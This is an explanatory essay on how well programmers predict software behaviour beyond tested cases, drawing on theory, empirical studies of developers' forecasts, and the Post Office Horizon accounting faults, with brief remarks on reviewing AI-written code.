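# How well programmers predict complex software outside tested scenarios, and what that implies for software safety and advanced AI

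## What does it mean to predict a program outside its tested scenarios?

A computer follows the fixed text of a program exactly, yet programs regularly do things their programmers did not expect. Programmers test a program on a selection of cases before release, but users then put it into situations that nobody tried. Anyone who relies on it in those situations is making an uncertain prediction about what it will do. These predictions matter most where a failure can kill someone, as in aircraft or medical devices. Some writers on artificial intelligence also cite the history of such predictions to argue that people who cannot foresee the behaviour of ordinary software should not expect to foresee that of advanced AI. Much of the disagreement about this history comes from using the words "bug", "tested" and "predict" loosely.

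### The vocabulary, with a shop till

A program's *specification* states what the program must do. For a shop till, it might be to show the sum of the prices in a customer's basket, in pence. Suppose the programmer stored the running total as a 16-bit number, which can't go above 65,535. The till would show the right total for a basket worth £655.35, but if the basket cost one penny more, the stored total would return to zero and the till would show £0.00.

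The undersized slot is a *fault*, a defect in the program or its design, from the day the programmer writes it, whether or not anyone ever buys that much. A *failure* occurs when the running program does something it shouldn't, such as giving a customer £655.36 of shopping for free. If nobody has noticed the slot in three years of use, the fault is *latent*. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, places an *error* between fault and failure, which here is the wrong number in memory. If the cashier cancels the sale before the total appears, the error disappears and no failure follows. Many errors never cause a failure, so a clean service record is weaker evidence of a sound program than it looks.

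*Verification* means checking that the till meets its specification. *Validation* means checking that it does what the shop and its customers need in practice, which includes checking the specification itself. Suppose the shop advertises three tins for the price of two, but nobody wrote the offer into the specification. A till that charges for all three tins passes verification but fails validation. Avižienis and colleagues count it as a failure when a program departs from its specification, and also when it follows a specification that misdescribed the job.

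A *tested scenario* is a combination of inputs, timing, internal state and surroundings under which someone ran the program and checked the result before release. Scanning bread and milk on a freshly started till is a different scenario from scanning them after ten thousand sales, with a price update arriving between the two items. The *operational profile* is how often each kind of input and situation occurs in real use. A corner shop almost never sees a £655 basket, while a wholesaler may see them all morning, so the same fault can cause many more failures at the wholesaler.

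### Three predictions

Asking a programmer to predict the till's behavior could mean asking what it will show for a particular basket, whether its program contains a serious fault, or how often it will show a wrong total over the coming year. Skill at one of these predictions carries over to the others less than one might expect.

Someone who reads the code and spots the 16-bit slot knows that there is a serious fault and can work out what the till will do with any basket. They may still have no idea how often it will fail, because that depends on the customers, and the code contains nothing about them. A shop manager with a year of corrected receipts may know that one total in twenty thousand was wrong, and can reasonably expect a similar rate next year if people go on shopping in the same way, without knowing which totals will be wrong or why. A programmer who predicts correctly for every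 basket they think of may conclude that the program has no fault because they never thought of a £700 basket.

Avižienis and colleagues make a similar distinction in what they call fault forecasting, which separately estimates the present number of faults, their future incidence and their likely consequences. The number of faults is a poor guide to their future incidence, since a hundred faults in screens that nobody opens cause less trouble than one in the adding routine.

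Repairing a fault is also different from predicting it. Once somebody has noticed the undersized slot, they can widen it in a few minutes, but the shop will not recover the groceries it has already lost.

### Why a passed test says less about its neighbours than in a bridge

If a bridge sags slightly under 40 tonnes of lorries, engineers can be confident that it will sag by nearly the same amount under 39 or 41 tonnes. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, which the software engineer David Parnas (1985) wrote on resigning from a US missile-defence advisory panel, explains why they can't have the same confidence about programs. Continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products. A small change in the input to such a function always produces a correspondingly small change in the output, so the product can hold no hidden surprises.

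This holds only while every component stays within its normal operating range. Near a bridge's buckling load, a little extra weight has a large effect, but engineers can calculate roughly where that load lies and keep well below it. In the till, going one penny over the limit turns a correct total into an absurd one, and the totals just below the limit give no warning.

According to Parnas, discrete machines built before digital computers had few enough states for engineers to test every one. Computer hardware has an enormous number of states, but manufacturers assemble it from many copies of small circuits, each of which they can test exhaustively. Software also has an enormous number of states, but it lacks this repetition. Splitting a program into small modules helps because a person can analyse each module completely, but real systems have many modules, and the surprises then come from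 how they interact. Parnas thought this difference between software and hardware was fundamental and that better technology would not remove it.

Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2012) answered that argument in *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* by showing that many everyday programs are continuous. Sorting is their simplest example. If each number in a list changes by at most one, the number at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most one. Adding up a shopping bill is continuous too, since raising the price of milk by a penny raises the total by a penny. For programs like these, a passed test gives some evidence about nearby inputs, and random testing is more likely to cover what the program can do because the output has no isolated spikes to miss.

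This supports the comparison with bridges only for parts of a program. Chaudhuri and colleagues accept that complete software systems are rarely continuous, and some of their own examples are mixed. As the roads on a map get longer, the length of the shortest route changes gradually, but the route itself can change suddenly. Some jumps are intended. A till that takes £5 off any basket of £50 or more has to charge £49.99 for a £49.99 basket and £45.00 for a £50.00 basket. The mathematical model that Chaudhuri and colleagues use also gives real numbers unlimited precision, so it leaves out faults caused by the limited size of real memory slots. Finding out where a test result extends to nearby inputs requires studying the code, and more testing is no substitute.

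### Counting the cases

It is natural to ask why testers do not simply try everything. Consider a function that takes two whole numbers of 32 bits each, which is small by the standards of commercial software. Each number has 2^32 possible values, about 4.3 billion, so the number of input pairs is

2^32 × 2^32 = 2^64 ≈ 1.8 × 10^19.

At a billion tests a second, that takes roughly 585 years. A million computers running in parallel would finish in about five hours. But if the result also depends on one more 32-bit number, left in memory by an earlier calculation, the same computers would need about 2.5 million years. The order and timing of events multiply the number of cases further.

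This arithmetic makes it impractical to test every pair, but a few thousand tests may still reveal a lot about the rest. If the program handles every pair in the same way, with the same few instructions, a few tests and a careful reading of the code may be enough to predict what it will do with any pair. How much the tests reveal depends on how many different ways the program treats its inputs and whether the tests covered them all.

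Even a very small program can give the right answer for many inputs and then fail on the next one. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs*, Stephen Wolfram searched simple Turing machines, which are idealised computers that read and write symbols on a tape according to a short table of rules, for ones that add one to a number. One machine is right for every input from 0 to 14 but turns 15 into 20. A slightly larger one is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72. These failures follow a pattern, because 15 and 63 are all ones in binary and adding one to them means carrying through every digit. A tester who thought about carrying would have tried them early.

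Sometimes the outputs contain no such clue. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described a program on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from these outputs to predict the output for any untried number. With enough patience, he could have worked out an output from the program itself, but his challenge was to predict it from test results alone.

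### What the impossibility theorems rule out

People sometimes cite two theorems as proof that nobody can predict software. The older is Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which shows that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. To see why, suppose such a procedure existed. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own text and does the opposite of what the procedure predicts, looping forever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs forever". The prediction would be wrong for that program, so no such procedure can exist.

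Rice's theorem, published in 1953, extends the result about stopping to any question about what a program computes, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. One such question is whether a program always gives the right total. No single method can answer it correctly for every possible program.

Both results concern methods that must work for all programs, including those written to defeat them. Neither prevents us from knowing that a particular till adds correctly, or that a program will stop if it steps once through a basket of at most two hundred items. Because of the theorems, automatic checkers give up on some programs. The checker that Chaudhuri and colleagues built never certifies a discontinuous program as continuous, but it fails to certify some continuous ones. The theorems also assume unlimited memory. A real computer has finitely many states, so the obstacle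 is usually the arithmetic in the previous few paragraphs rather than a limit of logic.

Wolfram is more pessimistic than the theorems alone would justify. He argues that many programs are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find out what they will do is to run them. One symbolic expression in his collection shows no sign of stopping after 100,000 steps but halts at step 137,356,329. He thinks such behaviour is common even among tiny programs, and that there would be little point in running a program whose behaviour one could completely foresee.

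That last point treats two of the predictions as one. A shopkeeper uses a till because nobody knows a basket's total in advance, but can still be quite sure that the till will add it up correctly. Wolfram concedes much of this. People can prove some properties of even an irreducible program, and he gives proofs covering all 17 of the two-state Turing machines that correctly add one to every number. His evidence on how common surprises are comes largely from searching through every possible rule table of a given size. Programmers instead try, with mixed success, to write programs they can follow, so the rate of surprises in his collection is not much of a guide to the rate in a payroll system.

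### What the pioneers expected

The idea that a machine cannot surprise the person instructing it is older than the electronic computer. In *Notes by the Translator* (1843), Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's proposed Analytical Engine "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform." She was discussing whether the machine could originate anything. In an earlier note, she acknowledged that its punched cards "may give it wrong orders", though she expected far fewer mistakes than in calculating by hand.

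Turing responded to a later version of Lovelace's remark, which held that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replied that machines surprised him "with great frequency" because he did too little calculation beforehand, or did it in a hurry and then forgot what he had assumed. His explanation implies that he would have been surprised less often if he had calculated more carefully. He thought the objection rested on a fallacy, the belief that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it.

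Maurice Wilkes's computer at Cambridge, the EDSAC, first ran on 6 May 1949. Within about six weeks, according to Communications of the ACM (2011), he had discovered that getting programs right was harder than it looked. *The Discovery of Debugging* (Cox, 2008) quotes his memoir, in which he remembered walking between the machine and the tape-punching equipment when he realized that he would spend a good part of his remaining life finding errors in his own programs. *Debugging had to be discovered!* (Spinellis) traces another well-known wording of the story to a 1979 talk, thirty years after the event.

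Records from 1949 support the recollection. Wilkes's first substantial program was meant to solve the Airy equation, and its 126 lines contained 20 mistakes, according to *Paradigms Past* (Dr. Dobb's Journal, 1999). *The Airy Tape* (Campbell-Kelly, 1990) examines a surviving paper tape of an undebugged EDSAC program from that year and uses it to show how far early programmers had failed to anticipate the problem. Cox uses the EDSAC log to correct the claim in *Paradigms Past* that the machine's first three programs ran flawlessly. The second program, a table of prime numbers, was wrong on 7 May, and a correct version ran two days later. These mistakes showed up as soon as somebody ran the program, so they are evidence about programmers' confidence before any testing, but little evidence about the faults that testing leaves behind. By 1951 Wilkes and two colleagues were warning readers of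 their programming textbook that a program rarely works the first time.

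## How accurate are programmers' predictions when researchers measure them?

The stories about Wilkes and the EDSAC are recollections. Researchers can measure how well programmers predict by recording their predictions before the outcome is known and comparing them with what happens. A few groups, mostly in Scandinavia, have done roughly this with programmers at work. The programmers predicted which parts of a program would have to change, whether a job would bring unpleasant surprises, or where the faults were. Other researchers have shown people a few lines of code and asked what the computer would print.

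### Which parts of a program will change

Before a company adds a feature to an existing program, somebody has to predict which parts of the program will need to change. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed developers making these predictions over four years at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson. The developers made them as part of their normal work, and the project used them to estimate costs and choose which features to build, so the developers had a practical reason to get them right.

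The developers predicted that 30 of the program's 136 classes, the units into which programmers divide C++ code, would change. According to Jönsson and Lindvall's *Impact Analysis*, 94 changed, including all 30 that the developers had predicted. A random choice of 30 classes would have included about 21 that changed, so the developers clearly knew something about their program, but they missed the other 64 classes that changed.

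Counting the 42 classes that they rightly left off the list, the developers were right about 72 of the 136, or 53%. That sounds a little better than a coin toss, but someone who knew nothing and predicted that every class would change would have been right 69% of the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement p_e that one would expect if the predictions had no connection with the outcomes:

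kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.53 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.22.

A kappa of 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Jönsson and Lindvall call 0.22 fair.

For individual features, the number of classes that changed ranged from exactly the number predicted to seven times as many. Some features that looked small turned out large and vice versa, which is a problem for a company choosing between them on cost. The perfect score on the 30 named classes also slightly overstates the developers' accuracy, because some of those classes changed for a different feature than the developers expected.

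The Ericsson developers were unaware of both their strengths and their weaknesses at prediction. In a companion paper, *Traceability aspects of impact analysis in object-oriented systems* (1998), Lindvall and Sandahl report that the engineers said they were sure about the number of classes to be changed and less sure about the hours of work. Yet their predictions of the number of classes were often too low. People who build spreadsheets also tend to be overconfident in their work.

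One remedy is to ask for an optimistic prediction and a cautious one, then use past projects to estimate where the truth usually falls between them. Jönsson and Lindvall warn that a cautious prediction covers so much of the program that developers often can't believe it. In this case, a list covering two thirds of the program would have been about the right length.

### Whether a job will bring surprises

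In *Impact of Experience on Maintenance Skills*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg (2002) studied 54 maintainers, people who fix and extend existing programs, at a Norwegian company with more than 70 applications for tasks such as payroll and billing. They asked each maintainer about one job. After the maintainer had understood the specification but before design began, they asked, "Do you think you know how to solve the task?" They urged maintainers to say yes only if the risk of a major unexpected problem was very low. As soon as the job was finished, they asked whether such a problem had occurred.

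Major unexpected problems came up in 18 of the 54 jobs. They affected 10 of the 33 maintainers who had said "yes" (30%) and 8 of the 21 who had said "maybe" or "no" (38%), a difference that could easily be due to chance with numbers this small. If "yes" is counted as a forecast of no major problem and the other answers as a forecast of one, 31 forecasts were right. That gives a kappa of about 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the wrong forecasts, 10 were too optimistic and 13 too pessimistic, so overconfidence alone doesn't explain the errors.

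Jørgensen and Sjøberg then tried a rule that predicted problems for any job involving 75 or more lines of code. The rule made 19 mistakes and the maintainers made 23. The rule had an advantage, because it used the actual size of each job, which nobody knew until the job was done, and the researchers chose the cut-off using the same 54 jobs. It is probably fairer to compare the maintainers with a forecast of "no problems" every time. That forecast would have made 18 mistakes, fewer than either the rule or the maintainers, although all 18 would have been missed problems, the more harmful kind of mistake.

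More experienced programmers did not predict more accurately. Median experience was 6 years among those who predicted correctly, 5.5 among those who were too optimistic and 7 among those who were too pessimistic. A study of this size could have missed a real difference of a year or two, so it can't show that experience is useless for prediction.

Experience with the same program did seem to reduce surprises. Maintainers who met a major problem had looked after the program for a median of 1.25 years, against 3 years for those who did not. (These figures follow the paper's raw data; its text swaps them.) Of the 21 people who had helped write the part they were changing, 4 met a major problem, compared with 14 of the other 33. General experience mattered only at the very start of a career. All four jobs done by people with two years or less in the profession ran into major problems, and after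 that there was no clear trend. Jørgensen and Sjøberg ran eight statistical tests, and none passes the stricter threshold that so many tests require, so no single result is conclusive. However, the results on familiarity with the particular program are all in the same direction.

Maintainers who met fewer surprises were no better at predicting them, which Jørgensen and Sjøberg blame on poor feedback. Maintainers found out when a job had gone badly, but nobody checked what the forecast had left out. Better feedback may not be enough, however. In early results from follow-up studies, most developers who learned immediately how accurate they had been did not improve, though a few improved quickly.

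Some developers left very unlikely problems out of their forecasts, which is a mistake when there are many such problems. If a job can go wrong in fifty independent ways, each with a 1% chance, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Colleagues also rewarded confidence by judging confident forecasters more knowledgeable, even when cautious ones had clearly been more accurate.

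### Where the faults are

Testers rarely have time to examine all of a program closely, so it would help to know where its faults are. In *Statistical models vs. expert estimation for fault prediction in modified code*, Tomaszewski, Håkansson and colleagues (2007) asked eleven experts on two large Ericsson systems to rank recently modified components, each made up of several classes, by how many faults per line they expected. They compared these rankings with the predictions of simple statistical models. The model for individual classes predicted roughly one fault for every 500 lines added or changed, then divided that number by the size of the class.

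The researchers scored each ranking by how many of the known faults testers would find if they inspected the code in that order. The experts generally beat a random order, but on the first system the class model improved on a random order about three times as much as the best expert did. On the second, the experts kept up with the model for the first 15% of the code and then fell behind. The experts on the first system had about five more years of experience with their product than those on the second, but this made little visible difference.

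An earlier paper on the first system, *The Accuracy of Fault Prediction in Modified Code*, compares the choices of its six experts with the true ranking. Each expert named between 5 and 8 of the 35 components and said that beyond a certain point the order would be random. Together they named 15 components, of which 8 were among the true worst 15. Choosing 15 at random would have found six or seven on average. No expert named any of the four components with the most faults per line. The experts then met to agree on a joint list, which was one of the least accurate. It contained only four components, whose true positions were 6th, 8th, 10th and 17th.

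The comparison was slightly uneven. Much of the model's advantage came from ranking 249 separate classes, a task the experts considered unmanageable. The model also counted every fault equally, so the experts may have been better at finding the serious ones. But the experts made their rankings after development had finished, so they were not strictly forecasting, and anything they had heard about the faults should have helped them.

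Programmers' predictions look more accurate in a much larger study, *An Industrial Study on the Risk of Software Changes*. Shihab, Hassan and colleagues collected a year of data from more than 450 developers of mobile-phone software. When submitting a change, developers could mark it as risky, meaning that it needed extra review or testing, or as not risky. They labelled about 7,000 changes, or about 40% of the total. Only 3.1% of the changes they marked as not risky introduced a fault.

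We can't judge how good 3.1% is without knowing the overall share of changes that introduced faults, which the company kept confidential. If that share was also around 3%, the labels carried no information, but if it was 15%, the developers were very good at recognising safe changes. Shihab and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of the "risky" labels, partly because those changes got extra scrutiny that may have removed their faults. Labelling was optional, so developers may have left the box blank when they were unsure. They also meant different things by "risky". Facts about the changes themselves accounted for only 4.4% of the variation in the labels, and adding the developer's name raised this to 32.6%.

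Of the changes that developers wrongly marked as safe, 70.8% were linked to other changes, for example because they relied on something a colleague had recently modified, compared with only 7.4% of those rightly marked as safe. Since 3.1% of all changes marked as safe introduced a fault, these percentages imply that about 23% of the linked changes marked as safe did so, compared with about 1% of the rest. The developers knew about the links, which were recorded in the log of each change, but underestimated their effects. This fits Parnas's view that people can understand each module completely and still be surprised by how the modules interact.

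### What a few lines will print

Programmers might mispredict large programs only because nobody can keep a whole one in mind. Experiments on reading code remove that difficulty by using programs short enough to see all at once.

In *Understanding Misunderstandings in Source Code* (2017), Dan Gopstein and colleagues tested small patterns taken from code known to be confusing. The 73 participants misread these patterns, which the researchers called "atoms of confusion", significantly more often than plainer versions that did the same thing. In a second experiment with longer programs, 43 people also made more errors on the confusing code.

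Langhout and Aniche (2021), in *Atoms of Confusion in Java*, repeated the work in another programming language with 132 computer science students. One of their patterns is a number that starts with a zero. A reader may take 013 for thirteen, but in Java a leading zero marks a base-eight number, so the value is eleven. Each student saw seven short programs, some containing a pattern and some not, and wrote down what each would print without running it. For 7 of the 14 patterns, mistakes were between 2.7 and 56 times more likely than with the plain version.

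Those ratios are weak evidence of how often people misread ordinary code, because the researchers chose the patterns for being confusing. But the patterns are common. *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* (2018) counted them in 14 large C and C++ projects, including the core of the Linux operating system, and found one every 23 lines on average. Changes that fixed a fault were 1.25 times as likely as other changes to remove one of these patterns, according to a summary in *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026). This modest link doesn't show that the patterns caused the faults.

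People mispredict the output of these snippets for several reasons. In *Thinking Aloud about Confusing Code*, Gopstein, Fayard and colleagues (2020) had developers explain their reasoning aloud as they worked out the output. Some had never met the pattern, some gave it the wrong meaning, and some lost track. The researchers came to doubt whether a correct answer is enough to show that someone has understood the code. A reader can reach the right output through faulty reasoning, which may then fail on the next input.

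*Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024) combined eye-tracking with recordings of programmers' brain activity and found a distinctive electrical response to confusing code. *How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (2025) compared people with large language models, AI systems trained on huge amounts of text that can also write programs. The models' perplexity, a measure of how low a probability they assign to the text, rose in the same places as the human signals of confusion. If people and models also make mistakes in the same places, having one check the other's code would be a less independent check than it appears.

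Someone reviewing AI-written code is in much the same position as these participants, because they must predict the behaviour of code they did not write. We can't take an error rate for reviewers from these experiments, because reviewers usually read far more than a few lines, but can also run the code and ask questions about it. Not having written the code may be a further handicap, since in the Norwegian figures, maintainers who had helped write the code they were changing met fewer surprises.

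### What a direct test would look like

Most of these studies measured something related to, but different from, the ability to predict how software behaves outside tested scenarios. Developers can badly underestimate how many classes they will need to change for a feature and still know exactly how the finished program will behave, because many of the extra edits may be routine. An expert can know which component is full of faults without knowing what will trigger them. The reading experiments did test predictions of behaviour, but only for tiny programs that participants could see in full. People who struggle to trace the effects of a change through a program are probably not much better at tracing the effects of an unfamiliar input, but none of these studies tested this.

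The samples are also narrow. The workplace predictions that researchers could score most fully came from one Ericsson project in the 1990s, 54 people in Norway and eleven experts. The Norwegian maintainers worked largely in older languages such as Cobol. Jørgensen and Sjøberg expected the obstacles to learning from experience to be much the same in more modern companies, but called for a repeat of the study there.

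A direct test would start with a finished program and a record of every scenario its programmers had tested. Someone else would then choose, say, a thousand situations missing from that record, ideally sampled from real use, because the programmers would pick situations they had already thought of. For each situation, the programmers would write down what they expected the program to do and how likely it was to fail. They would also estimate how many of the thousand would fail. The researchers would run the program only after collecting these predictions, and independent judges would decide what it should have done in each case.

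The Brier score is a better measure of these forecasts than the percentage that were correct. If 20 of the 1,000 situations led to a failure, a programmer who always said "it will work" would be right 98% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability of failure and what happened, counting a failure as 1 and a success as 0, so lower is better. A programmer who knew only the overall failure rate and said 2% every time would score 0.0196. Suppose another programmer gave 30 situations a 50% chance of failure and the other 970 a 0.5% chance. If 15 of the 30 failed, along with five of the 970, that programmer would score about 0.0125.

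Such a test would take a lot of work, mainly because failures in a well-tested program may be so rare that a thousand situations contain none. Researchers could avoid this problem by using an early version of a program whose faults were recorded later, and recruiting programmers who didn't know about those faults. But these programmers would be outsiders, without the close knowledge of the program that seemed to help in Norway. To test the programmers who wrote the program, researchers would have to collect their predictions before release and wait for failures to occur.

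## What do failures in accounting software show?

In 2019 the High Court in London compared an expert's prediction about Horizon, the large accounting program used in Post Office branches, with the record of its failures. The dispute was over whether Horizon's faults could have caused the losses that the Post Office had blamed on the people running the branches. The expert made the prediction after the program had been in use for nearly twenty years and had access to its makers' fault records, so it should have been easier than a prediction made before release.

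### What Horizon did, and who took the blame

Subpostmasters run post office branches under contract, often alongside a shop. The Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon across its branches in 2000 and moved to a new version, Horizon Online, in 2010. Fujitsu ran both. As the judge, Fraser (2019), explained in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, Horizon recorded each sale, bill payment and delivery of cash or stock. At the end of a trading period of four or five weeks, it calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. The subpostmaster compared that figure with what was there, and if there was less, the branch had a shortfall.

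The Post Office blamed the shortfalls on carelessness, mistakes or crimes by subpostmasters. Courts convicted about 1,000 people over 16 years, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. About 236 went to prison, according to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, thinks there is a real possibility that Horizon contributed to 13 suicides. The Ministry of Justice has since quashed 611 convictions under a 2024 Act, and victims had received about £1.44 billion by the end of January 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026).

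Fraser ruled in a case that 555 postmasters brought against the Post Office. He decided whether Horizon could create false shortfalls and left the claimants' individual losses to later trials. His findings therefore show what the software could do, but not what share of the shortfalls it caused.

### Three faults

Some places are too small for a full-time post office, so a subpostmaster from another branch opens a counter there for perhaps half a day a week. In October 2015, the subpostmaster at Dalmellington tried to transfer £8,000 in cash to one of these outreach branches, and Horizon recorded £32,000. *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (Fraser, 2019) explains how this happened.

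When a user logged on, Horizon ran a short program called a script. If the system later forced the user to log out, another script should have closed the first one properly, but it did not, and the unfinished script stayed on a list of incomplete tasks. When the user logged back in and recorded a cash transfer, the software checked whether this list was empty to decide whether the job was complete. The unfinished script was still on the list, so the delivery screen stayed open, and each further press of Enter recorded the same transfer again. At Dalmellington, the subpostmaster pressed Enter three more times, and the accounts recorded £24,000 in transfers that had not happened.

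Each step in this sequence is ordinary. A tester who tried a forced log-out or a cash transfer alone would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the failure occurred only when one came after the other and was followed by an extra key press.

Fujitsu searched its records for other transfers with duplicate identity numbers and found 112 potential occurrences between 2010 and 2015, including 65 in the first year. The Post Office or the subpostmaster had corrected 108 of them at the time. Fujitsu's support centre had received only one call about the problem, in 2015, and until late that year nobody had realised that a single fault caused these cases.

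The Callendar Square fault was in the older version of Horizon, which used a product called Riposte to copy records between a branch's counter computers. Software often "locks" records while changing them, so that nothing else can change them at the same time. Sometimes Riposte failed to release its lock, and the copying stopped. The counters then held different records of what had happened. If a subpostmaster was moving cash between the branch's stock units, the transfer could be recorded twice, presumably because a counter that had missed the first record would accept it again. The same problem could also freeze the system. The Post Office said that these failures ended in 2006, but Fraser concluded, partly from evidence from the Post Office's own expert, that they ran from 2000 to 2010.

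A repair to Horizon caused the Suspense Account fault. Subpostmasters could move an unexplained difference into a holding account called local suspense. In April 2011 Fujitsu found a problem with how Horizon archived the records of stock units that branches had deleted, and in July it changed the archiving. The change unintentionally left some suspense records from late 2010 in the table that Horizon used to produce each branch's trading statement. Trading periods repeat every year, so when the same period came round in late 2011, the old figures reappeared as if they were new.

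Fourteen branches had wrong balances as a result. One showed a loss of £9,799.88 and another a gain of £3,100, while some of the amounts were £161 or less. To reveal the problem, testers would have had to run the new archiving through a full year of trading periods or move the system's clock forward, neither of which is difficult once somebody has thought of it.

### The prediction that people would notice

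Robert Worden, the Post Office's expert, expected software errors in Horizon to appear often and uniformly across the branches, so that people would notice them. This was a sensible expectation for accounting software, because most of what Horizon did was addition, and a fault in the adding routine would have affected every branch at once.

Double-entry bookkeeping is another reason. In Worden's example, a farmer buys a sheep for 5 shillings. The value of the farmer's money list falls by 5 shillings and the value of the sheep list rises by the same amount, so the total doesn't change. A mistake in only one list changes the total, so the farmer can see at once that something is wrong. Worden called this "error repellency".

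One Horizon fault behaved much as Worden expected. In February 2007 an update introduced an error into the routine for returning cash to the Post Office. If a subpostmaster entered two identical bags of coins on separate lines, instead of on one line with a quantity of two, Horizon deducted only the first from the branch's cash balance. Many people entered bags that way, and the service desk received 526 calls about the problem. Fujitsu withdrew the update overnight, but 49 branches already had a cash imbalance.

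Fraser rejected the prediction as a general rule. Many of the faults appeared only after rare combinations of timing and user action, and their effects looked like human error. The Post Office's lawyers had argued that an outsider could not tell whether a subpostmaster had recorded a delivery twice by accident or because of an error on the screen. Fraser thought this helped the claimants rather than the Post Office, because it meant that the Dalmellington fault left no visible sign that it had occurred.

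Even a fault that affects all branches equally can escape notice. Horizon handled about 6 million transactions a day across roughly 12,000 branches. A fault that spoiled one transaction in a million at random would cause six failures a day across the country, but any one branch would see it only about once every 2,000 days, or five and a half years. The subpostmaster would probably assume someone had made a mistake. Only somebody who collected reports from all the branches could see a pattern. IBM also recorded faults this rare in its own products.

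Correcting discrepancies one at a time made the pattern harder to see. Worden told the court that the Post Office used a well-tested process 20,000 times a year to correct errors in cash deliveries, and that it worked whatever the cause of the error. From 2011 to 2014 the Dalmellington fault produced about eight potential cases a year, or about one in every 2,500 corrections if Worden's figure is a count of corrections. He was right that the process repaired the accounts, and on the evidence before Fraser, no subpostmaster had to pay for this fault. But staff could make these corrections for years without learning that the software was at fault.

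Worden went further and called faults repaired this way "transient". Fraser disagreed, partly because the corrections came from outside Horizon. They were answering different questions, since a subpostmaster who gets the money back has no lasting loss even though the program failed. The repair also depends on someone recognising the discrepancy as an error. That is easier for a cash delivery, where the sender has a separate record of the amount, than for a difference that exists only in one branch's books.

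Double entry did not always help, either. In a fault that appeared in 2010, if a subpostmaster pressed Cancel at a certain point in the end-of-period routine and then carried on in the same session, a discrepancy vanished from the screen but remained in the central accounts. This happened at about 60 branches, and no explicit message alerted them. The Post Office called the sequence of steps unusual, but Fraser saw nothing unusual in pressing Cancel when the figures don't match. They disagreed about the operational profile, and neither seems to have had a count of how often people pressed Cancel.

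The records also contain at least one prediction by an engineer. In August 2010 two counters at the same branch both accepted the same pouch of coins within about a minute. Gareth Jenkins of Fujitsu thought this should not be possible. Anyone reasoning from the design would have made the same prediction, because the design included a check on whether somebody had already accepted a pouch. But the programmers had given one item in the check the wrong name, so the check always came back blank and the software let the second counter go ahead. The error mattered only when two counters handled the same pouch at nearly the same time.

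The experts' table of alleged faults had 29 entries, but the court did not find that all 29 were bugs that created false shortfalls. *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (Fraser, 2019) lists five that could not or did not affect branch accounts. One of these came from communication failures outside Horizon, probably in equipment or lines from BT. Other entries covered more than one fault. The experts agreed only that they had seen strong evidence of lasting discrepancies from between 12 and 29 faults.

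The faults also varied greatly in how long they lasted. One involving reversed transactions occurred briefly in 2003, while a group involving recovery after interruptions had effects from 2010 to 2018. The table can't be used to calculate a failure rate for Horizon, because it includes only the faults that somebody found.

### What people knew and did not disclose

Horizon is a weaker example of unpredictable software than it first appears, because people knew about several of its faults while subpostmasters were still being blamed for shortfalls. The clearest exception is the Dalmellington fault, which nobody seems to have foreseen and nobody identified for more than five years.

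The failure in the Callendar Square case was largely one of disclosure. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that the problem had been "around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Fraser found that nobody had told the subpostmasters about it. A subpostmaster with a false shortfall in 2003 therefore did not know about a problem that Fujitsu had seen many times.

Some decisions involved neither complete ignorance of a problem nor an attempt to hide it. In the winter of 2011–12, the two branches with the largest Suspense Account discrepancies reported them to the Post Office, which wrote off the amounts and did not ask Fujitsu to investigate. The old figures reappeared a year later. This time a branch's report reached Fujitsu, on 25 February 2013, and by the 28th engineers had found the cause, a fault that nobody had predicted.

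Developers also deliberately left at least one suspected fault in place. The fault concerned cash leaving a branch, and the developers had recorded one affected branch, in May 2005. They judged the problem too rare to justify the risk of changing the code. That may have been sound engineering, since earlier repairs had introduced the faults listed in another of the table's 29 entries. But it is hard to defend leaving such a fault in an accounting system without warning the people whose accounts it might affect.

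The inquiry's first volume, which Williams published in July 2025, deals mainly with the human impact and compensation, but it also addresses who knew about the faults. According to City AM, it found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs, errors and defects, and that Post Office officials should have known. The Independent reported a stronger finding about the Post Office, that a number of senior people there knew, until the version changed in 2010, that the older Horizon could make errors. Williams wrote that managers at both companies "maintained a fiction" that Horizon's data was accurate.

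Who knew what, and when, is still unsettled. Computer Weekly's *Top 10 Post Office scandal stories of 2025* (2025) reports that the volume covered only a fraction of the inquiry and that a more substantial report will follow. The police have interviewed under caution 13 of 53 people of interest and hope to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

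### The legal presumption that computers work

Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors could rely on a computer's records only if they could show that it had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, just as the Post Office was starting to install Horizon. Since then, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

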